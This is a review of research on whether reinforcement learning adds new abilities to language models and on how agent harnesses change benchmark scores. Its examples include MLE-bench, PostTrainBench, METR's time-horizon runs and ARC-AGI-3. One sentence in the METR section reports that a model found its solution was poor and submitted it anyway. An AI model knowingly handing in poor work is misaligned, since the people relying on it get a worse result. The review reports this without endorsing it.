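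Yue and colleagues found that the trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test with tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts on the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. The pattern was the same in programming and in questions about images. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

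A base model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

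The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms and measured how far the trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so training had captured only part of the possible improvement, even on problems the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger model, R1. From R1's reasoning, the smaller model learned approaches it would rarely or never have produced itself.

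Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time kept a model within the limits of its base model. They restrict this conclusion to those methods and suggest that much longer training, or training in which the model acts over many turns, might change the result.

### ProRL and longer training

Nvidia's ProRL project took up the first suggestion in 2025. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, using several measures to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. Its developers argued that base models catch up only in areas where they are already well trained, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can add a good deal elsewhere.

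Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested that claim with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and up to 16,384 at each puzzle in the Reasoning Gym collection. They counted the questions each model solved at least once. The table gives the totals for ProRL's second version and two larger models trained by other groups.

| Trained model | Solved by both versions | Only after training | Only before training | Never |
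|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

After ProRL training, the model solved 48 of the 841 questions that the starting model had failed (5.7%), but failed 175 of the 2,563 that the starting model had solved (6.8%). These rates are close, and losses outnumber gains mainly because the starting model had already solved three quarters of the questions.

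Results vary widely from puzzle to puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version was right 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40% to ProRL's 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve outside mathematics, although it comes from only a few kinds of puzzle.

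The starting model in this comparison was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, not a true base model. It had therefore learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, which probably left ProRL less to add.

A "new" ability is also hard to define precisely. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in a strict sense training never creates an answer from nothing. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.04%. The dispute is therefore about whether training can make a practically unreachable solution reachable, and the answer depends on how many attempts one counts.

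### Putting known skills together

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills comes from experiments on composition, in which a model has to combine skills it learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Their models had to predict what a function does to a string of characters. The models first learned individual functions, without seeing one applied to the output of another. After reinforcement learning, they could work out such combinations and apply the ability in new settings.

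Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar progress on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes absent from their training. They learned balanced solutions such as (8 − 3) × (4 + 2) first, and remained unreliable on solutions with calculations nested on the right, such as 8 − (3 × (4 + 2)).

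Other experiments found much smaller gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had a model write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box and gravity, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

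*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the contrast with *OMEGA* to the kind of combination involved. A programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code without changing either, but a mathematical problem that needs two techniques may also need an idea about how to combine them.

Later experiments looked at what the training tasks have to contain. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B for the same number of steps on two kinds of task. One copy practised single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised whole sequences of operations. The copy trained on sequences did about as well as the other on single operations and much better on sequences. The copy trained on single operations improved little on sequences, and hardly at all on those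 that mixed insertions with deletions. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on the mixed sequences.

The tasks were hardest when the model had to work on several branches and later merge the results. All the models could do the single steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

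*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same lesson to ordinary training problems by joining them in pairs, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy when trained on these pairs, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

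*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. When the fine-tuning data included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the data had no multi-part problems, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned to combine functions without such examples.

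### Skills without a complete solution

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. She distinguishes between whether a model has all the skills a problem needs and whether it occasionally produces a complete solution. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer depends on the second, because a model that performs every step well still gets no signal if all its complete attempts fail.

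Qu's experiment used two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and then G gives 12134. Qu taught three small models to do F and G separately, trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples of sequences combining the two as well, and then put all of them through the same reinforcement learning. She tested them on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts each. Every problem used two to four operations, including both F and G.

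| Model | Mixed examples | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |

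Without mixed examples, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem, and reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. With a hundred mixed examples, they occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 by 39 points in one Qwen model and 27 in the other.

Gemma improved without any mixed examples. Qu later found in its training logs that, before reinforcement learning began, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes seem to have been enough to start the improvement, and her test of 150 problems had been too small to detect them. This might also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw models learn combinations that the models in *Select and Improve* did not, since the same recipe could succeed or fail depending on whether the model sometimes reached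 a complete answer by chance.

The table also shows two different effects of reinforcement learning. With 300 mixed examples, Qwen3 could already solve 89% of the problems within 64 attempts, and training mostly made it reliable. With 100 examples, training raised pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it also enabled the model to solve many more problems. Yue and colleagues found no such rise, perhaps because their models could already solve a fairly broad range of problems. But Qu allowed only 64 attempts, while Wu and colleagues used thousands, and the untrained copy might have caught up with more.

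One result doesn't fit the idea that a model needs to master the parts first. Some copies of the model saw G only within 300 mixed sequences. They failed almost every test of G by itself, yet reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that she has not shown that testing the separate skills helps predict the outcome when the model's rate of complete solutions is already known.

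### What should come before reinforcement learning

Qu thinks the role of mid-training is to supply these occasional successes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with very small models support this view. According to Qu's summary, they found that moving part of a fixed compute budget to mid-training could substantially improve how well reinforcement learning carried over to new problems.

Other work suggests that developers should choose a starting model by more than its score. Gandhi and colleagues found that models improved less under reinforcement learning if they rarely checked their work or backtracked, and that further pretraining on text with many examples of both behaviors could get a stalled model to improve. Kang and colleagues found that the models with the best scores after fine-tuning were sometimes worse than others after identical reinforcement learning. The share of problems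 a model could solve when given many attempts was a better predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining. In Qu's account, this improved both pass@1 and pass@*k* at higher *k*, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. That fine-tuning step can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result, because their mathematics models skipped it and still lost coverage.

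A developer can also supply the missing successes during reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new approach. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the new approaches came from the teacher, the result agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, and the gain should not be credited entirely to reinforcement learning.

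### Chess as a test bed

None of these experiments varies the amount of pretraining in small steps and measures what the same reinforcement learning then adds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with chess. Doing it with ordinary language models would have required pretraining many of them from scratch, at great expense, on text so varied that no one could tell which ability came from where. Chess has a small set of legal moves, a program can check every move exactly, and there are records of an enormous number of games. Small models also learn to play well enough to show the effects of differences in training.

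The researchers copied the usual stages of building a language model. They first trained models to predict the next token in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning then taught them to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, so their "reasoning" consisted entirely of chess moves. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models practised on chess puzzles and earned a reward only if they found every move in the solution.

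For the main comparison, Shen and colleagues took models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and ran reinforcement learning from each. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They counted the computation in both stages, including the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. With that included, each token in reinforcement learning takes about 10*N* FLOP for a model with *N* parameters, compared with 6*N* in pretraining.

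### How pretraining changes the return

To relate the stages, Shen and colleagues started from a curve that Khatri and colleagues had proposed in 2025, in work known as ScaleRL. It describes how a fixed model improves as reinforcement learning compute *C* grows:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}$$

*R*₀ is the performance before reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training. At *C*mid the model has made half of the possible gain, and *γ* sets how steep the curve is. Estimating the ceiling requires runs that come close to it, and most of the chess runs were too short.

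They therefore fitted only the rising part of the curve, which is nearly a straight line when one plots performance against the logarithm of compute. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the line. Their law is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *R* is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*ref a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term gives the model's level at the reference amount, and the second gives the gain for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

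Pretraining loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning very well. The absolute rank correlation between the two was already 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and it was 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted performance before reinforcement learning less well. The differences between weakly and strongly pretrained models therefore persisted through a long run and, if anything, became clearer. For the 20-million-parameter models, the only ones with enough data for the full curve, lower loss also went with a higher performance ceiling.

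The gain per tenfold increase was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale. It was also larger for models with more parameters, but this effect was smaller. In this law the two stages partly multiply each other, because the size of the second term depends on both, and this produces the same kind of surplus as in the invented two-by-two table.

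Some of that surplus may come from measuring the gain in success rates, which tend to move most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends. A stronger model that starts nearer the middle can gain more points without actually learning faster. A related effect appeared on the easiest puzzles, where the best models were close to full marks and seemed to gain little. The paper advises against applying the law outside the range tested.

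The data also suggest how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, it was best to put nearly all of it into pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models. Shen and colleagues also used their law to search over many possible splits, and they estimate that reinforcement learning's best share rises from about 20% at the budget suited to a 50-million-parameter model to 28% at the budget suited to a 680-million-parameter model.

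This applies only to pass@1. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, and spending compute on more pretraining often raised it further than spending the same amount on reinforcement learning. The best split of compute between the two stages therefore depends on whether a developer needs one dependable answer or can check sixteen answers.

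### What reinforcement learning did to the moves

Because each chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could compare the probability of each move before and after reinforcement learning. If training only sharpened the model's existing preferences, every probability would change by the same rule, with likely moves becoming more likely by a predictable amount. That rule described the average change but fitted many positions poorly.

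On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, leaving the correct one out of the top three. Because gains on some hard puzzles came with losses on others, pass@1 could rise while pass@16 barely changed.

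Shen and colleagues take the recovered moves as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen, but the 5% threshold is generous. A move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time, so Yue and colleagues could reasonably say that the model was already able to make it. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model would solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts. A model that learned to prefer all three would in practice have gained the ability to solve the puzzle.

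The models' written continuations also covered more alternatives but did not extend further ahead, and the models still had trouble finding lines of more than five moves.

To test whether these results held outside chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical and other text, saving 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version and applied the same reinforcement learning. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted better results afterwards, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. All 14 versions were the same size, so the experiment tested the effect of more data but not more parameters.

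### How far small experiments reach

The largest pretraining budget in the chess sweep was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 13,000 times less than Meta used for Llama 2 70B. The mathematics model took roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 700 times less than Llama 2 70B. Shen and colleagues say their results apply to a controlled setting and are not forecasts for language models.

Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the division of compute. When the 2022 scaling law was fitted to chess, the exponent on data was 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language, so adding games reduced the loss much faster than adding text does. The 20–30% share for reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of the right share for a frontier developer. In addition, a setting meant to help the models handle longer sequences was mistakenly inactive during fine-tuning. Correcting it helped the small models most, so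 some comparisons between model sizes may be slightly off.

The losses of coverage that worried Yue and colleagues may also be smaller in larger models. In Wu and colleagues' data, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL could no longer solve 6.8% of the questions that its starting model could solve, compared with 3.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.9% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. These models also had different starting points and training recipes, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

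Qu's main result should carry over better to frontier models, because it follows from the training algorithm, not the model's size. But a frontier model fails completely on fewer tasks, and its developer can give partial credit, start with easier tasks, or add solutions from an earlier model. The limit probably still exists for the hardest tasks, although we can't locate it with small experiments.

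Most of the pass@*k* evidence also comes from problems with a single short answer, whereas agents often do tasks with many steps. Suppose a job requires 20 steps to all go right. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish about one job in a million, and even 8,192 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model finishes 36% of jobs. The model could already do each step, but its ability to finish the job is new in practice. Reinforcement learning that only makes a model more reliable could therefore produce very large gains on long tasks. Developers may need to train on whole tasks to get these gains, since a pilot study by He and colleagues on tests of tool use found preliminary signs that practice on separate skills carries over poorly to tasks that combine them.

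## Experiments that keep the model and change the tools around it

Changing the harness around a model requires no training, so outsiders can test even the largest commercial models this way. They give one model the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores. The results range from no measurable difference to a gain of 60 points, depending mostly on which part of the harness changes.

### One turn of an agent's loop

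An agent works in turns. Suppose someone asks it to repair a program that fails a test. The harness first builds the context, the text that the model will read. This contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and a record of everything so far. The model then writes some reasoning, usually followed by a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs the failing test. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record, and starts the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of time or tokens.

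The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the record on every turn. Eventually the record exceeds the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The harness can then delete the oldest messages, or have the model summarise them and continue from the summary, a method developers call compaction.

Each of these steps can raise or lower a score. A model that can run its code can find its own mistakes, and one that loses its earlier findings may have to repeat the work. Many harnesses also add structure that the basic loop doesn't need, such as a rule for choosing which draft to improve next or separate agents that plan, write and review.

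### From chat to a working directory

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, changed these parts one at a time. Their main test was MLE-bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent trains a model on a competition's data and submits predictions, which the benchmark compares with the human entries to decide whether the agent would have won a medal. Most of the experiments used GLM 5.2, a large model with published weights, and every run had the same hardware.

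In the chat version, the model saw the task and a summary of the data, and had to write a complete program in one reply. The harness ran the program and, if it failed, sent back the error message so the model could try again. In the coding-agent version, the model worked in a directory with the data, where it could open files and run small tests before settling on a program. Both versions had six hours.

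Giving the model access to the working directory had by far the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another large open model, improved greatly, and the smaller Gemma 4 also improved. With access, GLM 5.2 did better than 55% of the human entries in an average session and won a medal 37% of the time. The harness executed code in both versions, so the gain came from letting the model decide what to run and when.

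The study also tested an early preview and the final release of both DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The final releases gained more from the working directory than the previews did. If each pair shares a base model, pretraining can't explain the difference, and the likely cause is that DeepSeek trained the final versions more on using tools. This is only suggestive, because the experiment doesn't show what DeepSeek changed between versions. The Pro pair is the more reliable evidence, because the paper's list of models appears to swap the two Flash versions.

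### Adding structure to a coding session

Once the model had a working directory, Brilliantov and colleagues tried adding the kinds of structure that published harnesses use. They first had GLM 5.2 produce a series of solutions over 24 hours, and compared four harness rules for where each new attempt should start: from the latest solution, from the best so far, from one chosen by balancing good solutions against little-explored ones, or from scratch. No rule was significantly better than another.

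They then removed the rules and let the model work in one 24-hour session, with a short reminder to continue whenever it stopped. The model won medals in 59.4% of runs this way, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than with the four search methods, and all four differences were statistically significant.

Part of the advantage came from choosing the final entry well. An agent doesn't see its true score, so it has to pick a submission using its own estimates. When the best submission of each run was picked in hindsight, the plain session and the fresh starts both beat about 71% of human entries. When the agents picked using their own estimates, the plain session lost 2 points and the fresh starts lost 7. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that independent attempts use different samples of the data to estimate their scores, which makes the estimates hard to compare, but they did not test this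 explanation.

Most further changes to the plain session made no clear difference or made it worse:

| Change to the plain session | Medal rate before → after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Add scheduled reminders of the time | 59.4% → 48.9% | Yes |
| Remove the tools for running jobs in the background | 59.4% → 62.1% | No |
| Remove those tools and the one that reports hardware use and time left | 59.4% → 50.6% | Yes |
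| Encourage the model to delegate work to helper agents | 55.7% → 45.2% | No |
| Run three sessions at once on the same machine | 55.7% → 52.4% | No |
| Run three sessions that send one another messages | 55.7% → 33.3% | Yes |

The last three rows come from a harder set of 14 tasks, the others from a set of 29. The parallel sessions shared one graphics processor, so competition for hardware may partly explain their poor results. The model did worse without a tool that told it how much time was left, but it also did worse when the harness interrupted it with the same information. It seems to have needed a way to check the time, but no help deciding when to check.

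Extra structure did help in one case. Brilliantov and colleagues made six additions at once to the shorter, six-hour sessions, including delegation, a search tool for ready-made models and guidelines for checking results. GLM 5.2's medal rate rose significantly, from 36.8% to 41.8%. Most of the additions had effects too small to detect separately.

Another experiment tested memory by cutting the context window from a million tokens to 64,000. This forced the harness to summarise the record about nine or ten times per run, discarding about three quarters of the accumulated text each time. Half the runs still won a medal, down from 57.5%, and with only ten tasks the difference could be chance.

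### Complete harnesses for machine learning

To test complete systems, Brilliantov and colleagues compared their plain session with four open-source harnesses that other groups had built for this kind of work. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs, which the model writes in separate calls. In Arbor, a coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and passes them to other agents to test. AiScientist gives one agent a fixed set of operations and written logs, and ScienceFlow runs workers in parallel. The table gives the percentage of runs that won a medal on 30 tasks.

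| Model | Plain session | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | – | 20.0 | 22.2 | – |

With the three stronger models, none of the four harnesses did significantly better than the plain session. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash could have been due to chance. With Gemma 4, the weakest model, MLEvolve beat 43% of human entries on average, significantly more than the plain session's 32%, but the difference in their medal rates was not significant.

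The choice of harness still matters. GLM 5.2's medal rate varied by 38 points across the five harnesses, nearly as much as the 45-point gap between GLM 5.2 and Gemma 4 in the plain session. Elaborate harnesses rarely did better than the simple one and could do much worse.

Some of the poor results came from mismatches between harness and model that had little to do with the harness's design. MLEvolve originally required GLM 5.2 to name a tool immediately, but the model needed to write its reasoning first, so every such call failed until Brilliantov and colleagues changed the setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote so much at its highest reasoning level that MLEvolve completed only about 18 search steps per run. At the medium level, MLEvolve completed 63 steps, and the medal rate on ten tasks rose from zero to 25%. The researchers corrected these problems before the main comparison, but they had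 built the plain session themselves and knew it better than the rival systems. They list unequal tuning as a possible limitation.

With GLM 5.2, the plain session also cost more than AiScientist for the same running time. It used about $12 of model time per run, compared with about $2, because it rereads its whole growing record on every turn. Renting the hardware for 24 hours cost more than either, at $24 to $85. For work that needs no expensive hardware, a harness that keeps the context short could still be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the score.

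### Developers' harnesses and generic ones

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a coding harness for their own models. If much of a product's ability comes from the harness, the model should do noticeably worse without it.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task from AI research. Agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to train small base models for tests of mathematics, science, programming and other skills. Three of the models running the agents worked both in their developer's harness and in OpenCode, an open-source harness that accepts models from many companies. Scores are weighted averages over the tests, and the small models scored 7.5 before the agents trained them.

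| Model | Developer's harness | Score there | Score in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex CLI | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1 | 17.3 |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved almost nothing in OpenCode. Rank and colleagues conclude that Codex CLI and Gemini CLI contribute substantially to the results, while Claude's advantage may come more from the model. But they ran each model only once in OpenCode, compared with three times in the developer's harness. The results in Gemini CLI had a standard deviation of 2.4, so Gemini's gap of 3.2 could easily be due to chance. OpenCode is not generally a poor harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6 in it, the second-best result in the study, and Brilliantov and colleagues built their plain session on it.

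METR found much smaller differences. It normally measures time horizons with one of two generic harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, a simple loop, the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one. Readers had asked whether these harnesses made the models look weaker than they are.

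METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with METR's earlier results for the same models in ReAct and Triframe, respectively. METR resampled the results many times to judge the role of chance. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness, but isn't statistically significant.

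METR also checked whether the commercial harnesses had too few tokens. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon. The runs also showed habits that may exist because a person usually supervises work in these harnesses. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

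These results show that a good generic harness can match a commercial one, but METR compared each commercial harness with whichever of its own two seemed to suit the model better. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex, which might work much better in Codex.

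However, METR had earlier tried GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the same model that did so badly in OpenCode, and saw no major improvement in Codex over its own harnesses. The model's failure in OpenCode was probably due more to a problem with that combination, or an unlucky run, than to a general dependence on OpenAI's harness.

Even a harness's own developers can find it hard to improve its performance with a given model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness, on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The share of problems solved did not rise significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

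Releases with more new features tended to solve more problems and use more tokens. Performance most often got worse after changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, perhaps because that code controls what the model reads. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users who notice such declines usually blame the model. Someone comparing benchmark scores from two dates can make the same mistake if the harness updated automatically in between.

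### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of a harness on a frontier model comes from how the harness manages memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that on the same set of unpublished games, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

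The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. By default, ARC Prize gives models no additional tools such as code execution.

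OpenAI had described the problem with the Standard harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action in a game, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

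OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was testing at the time. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gain in the same direction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
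| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning usually raised Astra's score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly affected it in the Provider Adapter harness. With no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter. Astra may therefore have used most of its extra reasoning in the Standard harness to recover what it had already worked out.

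Better handling of the long record may account for much of the gain by itself. In the last row, reasoning was set to none, so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. The scores can't settle which of the two changes mattered more, though, because they reflect both together and ARC Prize's policy is to report single runs, without averaging.

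The two harnesses also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the new model, which many reports compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added the other 37 points of the 92-point gap. We can't tell how much the adapter would have helped Sol on the same games, because OpenAI tested Sol's memory settings on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder.

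Which score is fairer, 62.7% or 99.9%, depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes a truly general AI should succeed with only its own notes. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model. Neither harness contains strategies for particular games, so Astra had to discover the rules itself in both.

A harness that contains such strategies can produce a high score that is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This makes unofficial results hard to interpret. For instance, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the agent software maker Strands Agents, claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the maker's own harness,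 while the official score is 30.16%. As far as is known, ARC Prize has not confirmed the claim, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Under an older approach, a person would have written these programs into the harness, but Astra needed the harness only to run them.

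### Whether post-training replaces harness design

Brilliantov and colleagues generalize from such cases, arguing that developers now train models to do what hand-designed harnesses used to do. When a model could only complete text, someone had to write software to run its code, return the errors and choose what to try next. A model with enough training as a coding agent can do most of this within one session.

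Their records of the sessions support part of the claim. They labelled the techniques in successive versions of each program and found that the agent began by working on all the usual stages, from preparing data to choosing a type of model. Later it concentrated on improving the score, for example by combining several models, although nobody had programmed it to make this shift. The plain session also used unusual techniques about as readily as MLEvolve, so the lack of a search tree had not limited it to standard ones.

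This shows that the model can organise its own search, but not where it learned to do so. The other evidence is that hand-designed structure helped Gemma 4 but not the stronger models. Gemma 4 was a weaker agent, but it is also smaller than the others and has a context window about a quarter the size of GLM 5.2's. Better pretraining could have made the structure unnecessary just as easily as better post-training. The DeepSeek previews come closer to isolating the effect of post-training, but they show that the later versions made better use of a working directory, not that they needed less elaborate structure.

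A proper test would train one copy of a base model as an agent, leave another copy without that training, and run both with and without the added structure. If post-training replaces the structure, the structure should help the copy without agent training and do little for the trained one. None of these experiments includes all four combinations.

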